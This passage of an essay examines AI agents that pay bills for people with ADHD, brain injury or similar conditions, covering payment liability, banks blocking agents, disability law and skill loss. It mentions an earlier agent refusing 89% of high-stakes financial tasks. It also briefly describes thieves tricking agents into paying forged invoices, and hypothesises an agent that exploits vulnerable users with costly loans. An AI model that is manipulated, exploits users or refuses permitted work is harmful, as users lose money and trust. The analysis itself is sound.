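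A human who holds one of these offices can use an agent as a tool, as they might use accounting software, and remains answerable for the result. This would suit the 71-year-old woman whose agent kept paying her bills after she lost capacity. Her son could hold a lasting power of attorney and supervise the agent, so she would have both the agent's help and somebody who owes her a duty.

### The forged invoice in the United States

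If Daniel lived in Ohio and the agent sent $1,850 from his bank account, the main federal rule would be Regulation E, which limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer counts as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, which reproduces the rule and its official commentary, contains an important exception. If the consumer gave someone a card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples. If the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

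Lawyers disagree about how clearly the law holds customers liable for payments made by their AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the question "largely settled" between customer and bank, with customers liable for the payments that result when they give their credentials to a human or an AI. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from Goodwin's reading, says only that consumers may be liable, and notes that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised.

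Daniel would probably struggle to get the $1,850 back from his bank, even if he argued that the exception covers only a "person", which the rule defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is just a tool, Daniel arguably made the transfer himself. If the company made the transfer, he gave an organisation access to his account.

The user would have a better case if a thief had stolen his login. Transfers by someone who got access through fraud or robbery count as unauthorised. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a consumer who is tricked into revealing account details has not given the thief access within the meaning of the exception. The same reasoning arguably applies when a thief tricks the agent into revealing them, but this is not settled law.

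Even when Regulation E protects the user, it sets reporting deadlines that people who leave bank statements unopened will often miss. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500. If the customer doesn't report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, there is no limit on losses from thefts after those 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented.

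If a thief takes money without using the card, the customer loses nothing taken up to 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the theft, but can lose everything taken later. Say a thief takes $200 from Daniel's account on the 15th of every month from March, and the bank sends that first statement on 2 April, so the 60 days end on 1 June. If Daniel reports the thefts on 1 October, the bank must refund the $600 taken from March to May, but he may lose the $800 taken from June to September.

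Some of the rules are more favorable to Daniel. Banks can't use a customer's carelessness as grounds for increasing the customer's liability, and they must extend the deadlines in extenuating circumstances. The commentary's examples are hospital stays and long trips, but a severe episode of depression seems comparable. Someone else can report the theft on the customer's behalf, although the bank may ask for documents. An agent that read the statements and alerted Daniel's friend within a week could therefore protect Daniel from a loss he would otherwise bear.

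Because of the exception, texting "stop" to the agent may not be enough when a user in the United States withdraws consent. The user remains liable until the bank knows that the permission has ended. The company could draft a notice to the bank for the user to send.

Some banks now say explicitly that customers are responsible for their agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported one such update to a bank's terms in November. But as Benton explains, a bank's contract can't make customers liable for more than Regulation E allows, so the new terms matter only where the exception already applies. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks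 As Legal Fights Loom* expect the issue to reach the courts.

### The same invoice in Britain

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a British bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. It can deduct up to £35, or more if the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent with their security details. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. For someone who leaves letters unopened, this is easier to meet than the American deadlines. EU rules are similar, with a limit of €50.

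Daniel's bank would probably reply that he did authorise the payment, since he told his agent to pay the builder. But since October 2024, a separate British scheme has required banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Banks can deduct up to £100 and refuse a grossly negligent customer, but they can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam.

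If Daniel had read the forged invoice and paid it himself, he would probably get at least £1,750 back. But the scheme covers consumers whom someone has deceived, and Daniel never saw the invoice, so his bank could argue that the thief deceived only a piece of software. Refusing him a refund for that reason would be harsh, because he wanted to pay his builder and the money went to somebody else, and an ombudsman might well side with him. Until someone decides a case like this, users may have less protection when their agent falls for a scam than when they fall for it themselves.

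### Paying by card, and suing the company

Credit cards usually give the user more ways to recover money. American cardholders lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, although Goodwin thinks an agent that exceeds its instructions would arguably still have the authority to use the card. The cardholder can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. In Britain, the card company shares the seller's liability for broken contracts on most items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

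These rights are less useful when the seller did nothing wrong. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight as instructed, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The airline has sold a valid ticket, so the traveller's complaint is about the agent's judgement.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's Dots agents use to shop, pays by card and keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that other agents will use cheaper payment systems that lack these protections, such as stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. A credit card is probably the safest thing to give an agent for ordinary purchases, as long as the user pays off the balance. But many landlords and builders accept only bank transfers.

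If neither the bank nor the card company pays, Daniel is left with a claim against the agent's company. In Britain, traders who supply a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, whatever their terms say. Daniel could argue that a careful agent would have phoned the builder before paying into a new account. Goodwin says that the United States has no specific rules for settling disputes between users and agent companies, so courts will have to consider what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

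This is awkward for Daniel if he can't remember what he told the agent in March. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instructions and keep records of them, but Daniel would need his own copy, because otherwise the company he is complaining about would hold the best evidence.

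Even a strong claim may not be worth pursuing. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many American consumers would bring small claims, because of the cost and because most online services' terms require individual arbitration. Filing a claim is also a long administrative task with deadlines, and the agent Daniel would normally ask for help belongs to the party he would be claiming against.

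American users might have a simpler remedy if the agent's company counts as a "financial institution" under Regulation E. The definition includes any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers, and the CFPB's guidance counts bill-payment services. Such a company would have to investigate errors and answer for them much as a bank does. Whether a company qualifies depends on how the product works, and one that only uses the user's existing login may not.

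### Why some companies block agents

Several large financial companies block or limit AI agents' access to their customers' accounts. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its clients, and that it sees one particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from acting for its retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits.

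Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says that letting agents log in this way is unsafe for clients and the firm. JPMorgan also cites potential threats to customers, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These concerns are reasonable because a password usually lets an agent do everything the customer can do. The banks also have an interest in keeping customers away from rival assistants, and Schwab is launching its own assistant.

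Financial companies disagree about what an AI agent may do with a customer's money. Schwab lets some AI models connect through a channel it controls, but doesn't let them move money. Robinhood, another broker, lets customers connect agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction.

United Airlines banned unauthorised AI agents on 11 November. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (United Airlines, 2026) mentions exposed passwords, unintended purchases and a rule that a human must confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) adds that United can cancel bookings that breach the ban, and that its chief executive also wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers.

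The rule about bags is a reason for a human to answer one question at check-in, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't find the flight and fill in the form. Agents can already stop partway, and Rijo notes that Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse almost immediately, but doesn't give Amazon's reasons. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent in 2025, it complained that the agent disguised itself as a human shopper and put customers' data at risk.

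Some companies also block agents by accident. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may reject an agent's legitimate purchases. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) wrote to a committee of the US Congress about people who lost access to their money after automated tools wrongly flagged their accounts. In 2022, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over a million people for improper account freezes and closures between 2011 and 2016. If an agent's unusual pattern of logins triggered a freeze, the user would have to make the calls to lift it, and avoiding such calls may be why they got the agent.

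If a bank blocks an agent from the user's account, the agent can often still pay a bill by card on the biller's website, but it can't check its payments against the bank statement. Read-only access would allow that check without letting the agent move money.

### Is a blocked agent a blocked assistive technology?

A bank that bans AI agents might still have to allow one that a customer needs because of a disability, just as a shop that doesn't allow dogs has to let in a guide dog.

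Recent writers on agents and accessibility mostly discuss other issues. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, notes that agents rely on some of the same website code as screen readers, so changes made for agents could help or harm disabled people. According to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026), a W3C discussion paper does not address access through agents. No court seems to have ruled on the guide dog argument, so its prospects must be inferred from general disability law.

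In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments when their practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. An impairment counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. This definition would include many people with ADHD or a brain injury, though not everyone who struggles with paperwork. American law similarly requires reasonable changes to policies, but courts disagree about how far it covers websites, and airlines come under a separate law.

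The user would first have to show that the ban causes a real disadvantage. Someone who missed payments for years and stopped after they began using an agent has good evidence. But the bank can point to direct debits, telephone banking and delegated access for a relative. These alternatives are a strong answer if the user only needs to pay a regular bill, but a much weaker one if the user has nobody to delegate to and needs help spotting errors or moving money between accounts.

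Showing that the adjustment is reasonable is harder. A bank can fairly say that it shouldn't have to accept every program that logs in with a customer's password, especially since agents make mistakes and thieves can manipulate them. It can also say that it can't tell a disabled customer's agent from anyone else's. Asking customers to prove a disability would be intrusive, and would add paperwork for people who already struggle with it.

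The bank has options between open access and a ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes systems that let businesses recognise verified agents and block the rest. A bank could let any customer connect a verified agent without disclosing a diagnosis. The agent would have read-only access, except that it could pay existing payees up to a monthly limit.

A claim for an agent to have unrestricted access with the user's password would probably fail, and perhaps should. A claim for limited, supervised access looks much stronger, particularly against a company that already offers it to other customers. Article 12 of the UN disability convention gives the claim for limited access some moral weight but doesn't bind banks directly.

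How well agents work will also matter. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a three-week study of eight blind people whose agent, running on the older model GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands that the researchers evaluated. An agent that fails nearly half the time is hard to defend as a necessary aid, but today's models are considerably better. Many sites are also hard for disabled people to use without help. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) reports that 95.9% of the top million home pages had detectable accessibility failures in 2026. Those automated checks look for problems such as missing image descriptions, so they are weak evidence of whether someone with ADHD can finish a form.

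### Exploiting a disability under the EU AI Act

According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells card-dispute software, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK in November 2026 dealt specifically with purchases by agents. But the EU's AI Act could apply to some of them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

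A system breaches the ban only if it exploits such a vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend the distortion, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. The harm can be financial and can build up over time.

The forged invoice wouldn't meet this test, because the agent made a costly mistake but didn't exploit Daniel's ADHD or change how he behaved. A cancellation page with too many steps probably wouldn't meet it either if he lost only €10 a month, although the page might break ordinary consumer law.

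An agent would commit a clearer breach if it learned which users never open its reports, offered them expensive loans late at night and hid the cheaper options. If the users took out loans they would otherwise have refused and fell into serious debt, all the conditions would plausibly be met. The company could argue that it targeted people who ignore reports, not disabled people. A regulator would then have to show that the system exploited difficulties caused by a disability, which would be easier if the company had advertised the agent to people with ADHD.

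The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Users don't receive the fine and would still have to recover their losses under national law.

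## Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Ruth's agent has dealt with her paperwork for six years. If her bank blocked the agent tomorrow, she would have to pay her own bills again, and she might do it badly. Skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through lack of use, is one possible cause, and probably the one her family would blame. People can also struggle without an agent for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

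### Four people without their agents

Suppose four people lose their agents for a month after using them for several years. The percentages in this table are invented.

| User | Bills paid on time before the agent | Bills paid on time without it afterwards | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 70% | Her skill faded |
| Maya, who got an agent when she left home at 18 | She had no bills | 70% | She never learned the skill |
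| Daniel | 70% | 70% | His skill wasn't reliable anyway |
| Joan, whose agent only prompted her | 70% | 90% | She learned a routine from the prompts |

During that month, Ruth, Maya and Daniel are indistinguishable. Distinguishing Ruth from Daniel requires an earlier record, which few people keep, although the late fees on old bank statements would serve as a rough substitute.

Even with a good record of Ruth's decline, the cause may be something other than the agent, such as a new illness, so researchers would need to compare her with similar people who never had an agent. Joan's improvement needs the same check, because she might have been recovering from her stroke anyway. Maya has no earlier record. To find out how an agent affects beginners like her, researchers would have to give agents to some of them at random and later test the whole group without an agent's help.

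### What happened when people gave back their pagers

The NeuroPage trials provide the most direct evidence because the researchers kept counting completed tasks after taking the pagers back. *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives figures for the 63 people in the 2001 trial who had a traumatic brain injury (damage from an outside force such as a fall or a car crash). Those who got the pager first completed 47% of their chosen tasks before getting it, 72% by the end of seven weeks with it, and 67% about seven weeks after returning it, so they kept roughly four-fifths of their gain.

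The people still waiting for a pager hardly changed over their first seven weeks (48% to 49%), so recovery with time is an unlikely explanation. Once they had pagers, they reached 74%, significantly more than the 67% the first group managed without them. So the first group, which had kept most of the benefit, might still have done a little better with the pager.

*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reports on 36 people who had had a stroke. The pager helped them while they had it, but as a group they fell back to where they had started once it was gone. They were older than the people with traumatic injuries, their injuries were more recent, and their executive function was poorer, so any of these differences might explain the result.

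The researchers then looked only at people with traumatic injuries and found that those with poorer executive function kept less of their gain, even after adjusting for demographic differences. The group was small, and the correlation may partly reflect how severe the injuries were. The researchers suggest that a few weeks with a pager can establish a routine that continues without it, but that executive dysfunction may prevent this. If so, the people most likely to want an agent to handle their bills are among the least likely to manage after temporary help ends.

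R.P., the woman with damage to both frontal lobes, is an extreme case. When Fish and colleagues gave her the pager again, her morning routine dropped from around 250 minutes to about 184. They took it away after 17 days, and over the next week the routine averaged 219 minutes. Her evening routine went back up from 37 minutes to 69. She took all three daily doses of her medication without prompting from her husband when she had the pager, but averaged fewer than two when she didn't.

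Nothing suggests that years of using the pager weakened R.P.'s abilities. Her IQ was 98 at 50 and 97 at 60, and most of her other test scores barely changed. Such tests can't rule out a subtle decline in executive function, but the simplest explanation is that she had the same difficulty all along, and the pager made up for it only while she wore it. Six months after the study, she was still using it, and the couple could accept morning invitations again.

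These results only partly apply to agents. A pager prompts people to do a task themselves, so every message gives them some practice, while an agent that pays the bill for them gives them none. Joan could plausibly learn a Monday routine from an agent that prompts her, but I would not expect anyone to learn one from an agent that does everything.

### What happens to skills that experts already have

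The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

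A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The two sets of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was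 not significantly different from their starting rate. Of the 13, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks like chance. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors used to the software's prompts may look less carefully when it's off, then recover after a while without it. A user who pays some bills and leaves the rest to an agent is closer to the Polish doctors, and one who loses the agent altogether is closer to the Norwegian ones.

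### What beginners fail to learn

There is better evidence on Maya's problem, because researchers can randomise who gets help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI weren't significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the sample as 52 people and adds that the AI group was weaker at reading code and finding errors, especially those who had used the AI passively.

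*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. The effect on later performance was about d = −0.42, which would put the average person who had had help below about two-thirds of those who hadn't.

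But help doesn't always hinder learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage was somewhat smaller when the researchers excluded students who had reported breaking the rules. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better work than those trained conventionally, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

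How people used the AI seems to explain much of the difference. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes's students gained most if they asked for explanations, and those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. People chose how to use the AI, so weaker or less motivated learners may simply have asked for more answers.

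An experiment in high-school mathematics avoids some of this problem because the researchers varied the tool. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse on a later test without it, while a tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm.

If an agent pays Maya's bills for her, she will probably learn little about paying them. She might learn a good deal if the agent showed her where to find the amount and the due date, then let her make the payment. But she would get less immediate help, which matters if she has ADHD and the rent is due.

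### Why Daniel has less to lose, and what he could still lose

None of these studies was about people with impaired executive function, and there are reasons to expect different results for them. The endoscopists were skilled before they used AI, whereas Daniel never paid his bills reliably, so he has less skill to lose. A 40-year-old with ADHD may have been paying bills for twenty years, and if that practice hasn't made her reliable, another year of it is unlikely to.

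However, Daniel is good at reading tariffs, spotting odd charges and working out what he can afford. He could never rely on himself to get started or to remember, but an agent that summarises every letter removes his practice at the things he does well. If an agent does cause skill atrophy in people like Daniel, it may therefore weaken the abilities they had kept, including the ones they need to notice its mistakes.

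Someone who hands over these tasks may also know less about their own affairs. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert discussed cognitive offloading, using a physical action, such as writing a list, to reduce the mental work of a task. People decide when to offload partly by judging their own memory, which they can misjudge. Someone with poor insight into their impairment may offload too little, while someone who has had years of late fees may hand over tasks they could do well themselves.

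*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) shows that people can retain little of the work they delegate. Right after a session, 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. In a later test, 12 of the 29 AI users could recall nothing, compared with one of the 26 other students. By analogy, Daniel may forget who supplies his gas even if he could still pay the bill. That is easier to fix than a lost skill, because he would only need a list of his accounts.

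Liu and colleagues' finding about persistence is more worrying for this group because many of them already have trouble sticking with dull tasks. If quick answers make people give up sooner, an agent could worsen that difficulty. But the trials involved solving problems, and nobody knows whether the effect would carry over to someone who has rarely managed to finish a benefits form.

### Restoring an ability or making up for it

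Clinicians treating people with brain injuries can try to restore a lost ability or compensate for it with support that may last for life. Someone who regains the ability to pay bills doesn't depend on a subscription or on a company that could close, and can supervise any help they still use. But practice takes effort that many of these people would rather spend elsewhere, and they may incur late fees while they learn. Someone who directs an agent well can also be independent without doing the bills themselves.

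For memory problems, the evidence favours compensation. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, found little support for repetitive memory drills. In one study they describe, patients who practised memory tasks and games felt their memory had improved but scored about the same on tests as people who had received no training. Computer programs that adapt to the patient have produced better test results, but evidence that they help in daily life is limited.

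Compensation can take a lot of work too. Gopi and colleagues describe a 19-year-old who needed six months of intensive training before he could use a memory notebook on his own. His memory was still very poor at the end, but he needed minimal help with everyday tasks. *George* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 1999) describes a young man with very severe memory impairments after a road accident who learned to live independently with NeuroPage.

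A person can hand over some tasks and keep practising others. Someone who can walk a little might walk round the garden for exercise and take a wheelchair to the bank. Similarly, Joan can practise by managing a magazine subscription herself and leave her rent to the agent.

How much practice is worth doing depends on the course of the condition. For someone in middle age with stable ADHD, I would treat lasting support as normal and practice as optional. Maya's position is different because she doesn't yet know what she can learn. She could handle a phone bill with prompts for her first year and hand it over if that goes badly.

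After a stroke or head injury, the person may be regaining the ability to do these tasks, and an agent that does everything could slow the recovery and hide it. Practice is most useful during this period. But the stroke patients who fell back to baseline show the risk of ending support on a fixed date. Someone with depression may recover fully between episodes, so the agent could offer some tasks back when the person feels well and take them over again when asked.

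For someone with progressive dementia, practising paying bills is unlikely to prevent the decline, and repeated failure could be distressing. It makes more sense to teach a few useful facts early, such as whom to ring about a worrying letter. Gopi and colleagues describe one way to do this, spaced retrieval, in which a helper tests the person on a fact at longer and longer intervals and shortens the interval after a mistake. It has worked for people with dementia in experiments.

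### Taking support away gradually

In a method called vanishing cues, therapists give as much of the answer as the person needs, then give a little less on each attempt. In one study, people with memory impairments learned computer terms better this way than by guessing and then seeing the answer. Another team couldn't reproduce the advantage, and Gopi and colleagues note that people may have trouble using what they've learned once they are outside the laboratory.

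An agent could apply the same idea to one bill. In the first month, it prepares the payment and Joan presses the button. After three successes, it opens the right page and she enters the amount. Later, it only tells her the bill has come. If she misses a bill, the agent goes back a step. It should also pay the bill itself just before the deadline if Joan agreed to this beforehand, although she might then put in less effort, knowing it will get paid anyway.

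The agent should stop fading its prompts when Joan's results start to get worse. For someone like R.P., that might mean keeping the reminder for life. The patients who did memory drills felt better without improving, so the agent shouldn't rely on Joan's impression alone. It should count how many bills she paid on time and how many of those she paid without a prompt. Otherwise, she may seem to have learned a routine that still depends on the prompts.

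*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that people can, in principle, restore a faded skill simply by resuming the practice that AI displaced. This is harder for people who have trouble starting tasks, because a practice session is one more task to start. The agent can schedule the practice and open the bill, but the user should choose what to practise. Joan may want to write to her landlord herself because she cares how the letter sounds. Daniel may only want to be able to log in and pay one bill, which he would need to do if the agent stopped working. Someone else may reasonably choose not to practise anything.

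### The day the agent is unavailable

A rough calculation shows how much a faded skill would matter if the agent were unavailable. Suppose someone has 40 tasks a month and would complete 70% of them alone. In a two-week outage, she would face about 18 tasks, and five or six would go wrong. If years with an agent had reduced her unaided rate to 60%, seven or eight would go wrong. About two of those failures would come from the lost skill, and the rest from the difficulty she had before she used the agent.

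If the agent disappeared for good and she found no replacement, the same ten-point loss would make her miss 48 more tasks a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a user should plan for a short outage before worrying about practice, and make sure a supporter or another agent could take over after a permanent outage.

The plan should leave the user very little to do. Standing orders or direct debits can pay rent and utilities whether or not the agent is working, as long as there is money in the account. Most other tasks can wait two weeks. The list of accounts and deadlines that Ruth needs in order to leave her agent would also work here, with the few items that can't wait at the top.

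People who have trouble getting started need something to interrupt them as well as a written list. R.P. filled in her paper checklist diligently, but it helped her much less than the pager did. The bank could send its own text alerts, and the company that runs the agent could use a separate system to message a supporter as soon as the service fails.

The user and supporter can rehearse the plan by switching the agent off on a day when nothing is due. If Daniel can't find the list or get past the bank's login page, his supporter can help him fix the problem that day. If he doesn't notice that the agent is off, the plan should begin with a phone call from his supporter.

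## Which choices should the agent bring back, and how?

Joan's agent can pay her phone bill without asking her, but it should ask before signing a lease. If it asks too rarely, it will make choices she wanted to make herself. If it asks about everything, she may leave its messages unanswered for as long as she once left her letters. An agent that handles 40 tasks a month and needs approval for each would send more than one request a day, and a user who answered half of them would have 20 tasks a month waiting.

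### What makes a choice consequential

A choice is consequential if the user should make it because of what they could lose, how hard it would be to undo, or how much it bears on their values. Its deadline, its effect on other people and its novelty also matter, though in different ways.

The cost of a choice includes any later charges it leads to. A free trial costs nothing today but £180 a year if it becomes a £15-a-month subscription. Being able to undo a choice can matter more than its price. Joan can rearrange a dentist's appointment with one phone call, but if she gives notice on her flat, she may never get it back.

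A choice can matter a great deal to someone without costing much money. Replying to an estranged daughter costs only a stamp, but the agent has no way to measure the harm of handling it badly. A choice may also affect someone else, as when Daniel's agent cancels a shared phone plan and his sister loses her number.

Novelty matters because the agent has little evidence of what the person wants. Thirty electricity bills may show it what Joan usually wants, but it has never seen her respond to a rent increase. After she has made the same kind of choice a few times, the agent has less reason to ask. A deadline limits how long the agent can wait for an answer and determines what happens if none comes, but it doesn't make the choice more important.

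A large sum isn't enough reason by itself for the agent to bring a bill back to Joan. Council tax may be one of her biggest bills, but she has no say in the amount, so the agent has almost nothing to ask her.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, from December 2026, distinguishes between letting an agent find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign the user up with a new provider. Only signing up commits the user, possibly to a two-year contract. Many tasks have a single step like this that commits the user. The agent can do all the work up to that step and then ask, so the user has only one question to answer.

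### What current agents ask about

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*). Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed, which would help in a dispute.

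OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check as a security measure, and it should stop a thief, or an agent acting alone, from spending the user's money. But a fingerprint only shows who approved a purchase, not whether they read the details. The design works much better for a new pair of shoes than for a monthly bill, because the shoes can wait if the user ignores the message for a week.

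Google's Gemini lets the user set a hard spending cap and pauses before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", Newsroom America reports. Users of PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, can restrict it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before any purchase (Fortune, July 2026).

A spending cap works while the user is asleep, ill or ignoring their phone, and it limits how much money a single mistake can lose. But it checks only the size of each payment. A cap of £100 per purchase would block a £130 gas bill that Daniel owes and allow nine £90 purchases he doesn't want. It would also let the agent give notice on his flat, because that requires no immediate payment.

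According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), its Dots agents also have written rules, in which users define what the agents can do on their own. A rule such as "ask before you change a supplier" could catch choices that a cap misses. But the user has to think of the rule before they need it, which is hard for people who have trouble planning.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained an earlier agent to ask the user before actions that affected the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction and before 91.0% of all relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It also refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, so it would rarely have paid a landlord who accepts only bank transfers.

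That agent also had a Watch Mode for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI wanted somebody to be watching in case of an attack or a mistake. This design would work very poorly for people who struggle to stay with a dull task, because the agent would stop whenever their attention wandered.

Constantin reports that OpenAI now expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Visa expects a similar change. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa thought consumers would still be asked to approve most early purchases by agents through a notification. The companies treat approval mainly as something people need until they trust agents, but Joan may trust her agent completely and still want to choose where she lives.

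### Saying yes without reading

If agents already ask reliably, the weak point is probably the user's answer. The best figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which would partly explain the high approval rate.

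Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Joan would probably take more care with her own rent. She would also see far fewer than 50 requests in a sitting. But she might be on a bus, while the testers were at their desks with nothing else to do. Nobody appears to have measured how often people with impaired executive function approve household requests without reading them.

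People also turn off questions that come too often. Anthropic found that 62% of its users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A household agent that asks constantly may end up with fewer checks than one that asks twice a week, because its user will eventually turn the questions off.

But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections will just be requests for changes. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the user will end up with. An agent switching Joan's energy supplier could ask her to approve opening the website, then entering her address, then submitting the form. She would find it much easier to judge one message that gave the new price, the contract length and the fee for leaving early.

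Anthropic responded by having the agent ask less often. An automated check now reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent looks for another way. In the same experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too big to dismiss for that reason. In late October the company announced that it would extend the check to most of its apps.

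An automated check of this kind could replace many of the questions that household agents ask for safety reasons, because it can detect that an action such as deleting a database is dangerous. Agents would still need to ask when they don't know what the user wants, since the check can't infer, for example, that Joan is thinking of moving nearer her daughter.

### What a question costs and what it saves

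In a 1999 paper, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then compared the expected value of going ahead, asking first and doing nothing. An agent that handles bills can use the same approach, but it would also need to account for the chance that a user with impaired executive function may not answer, or may approve without reading.

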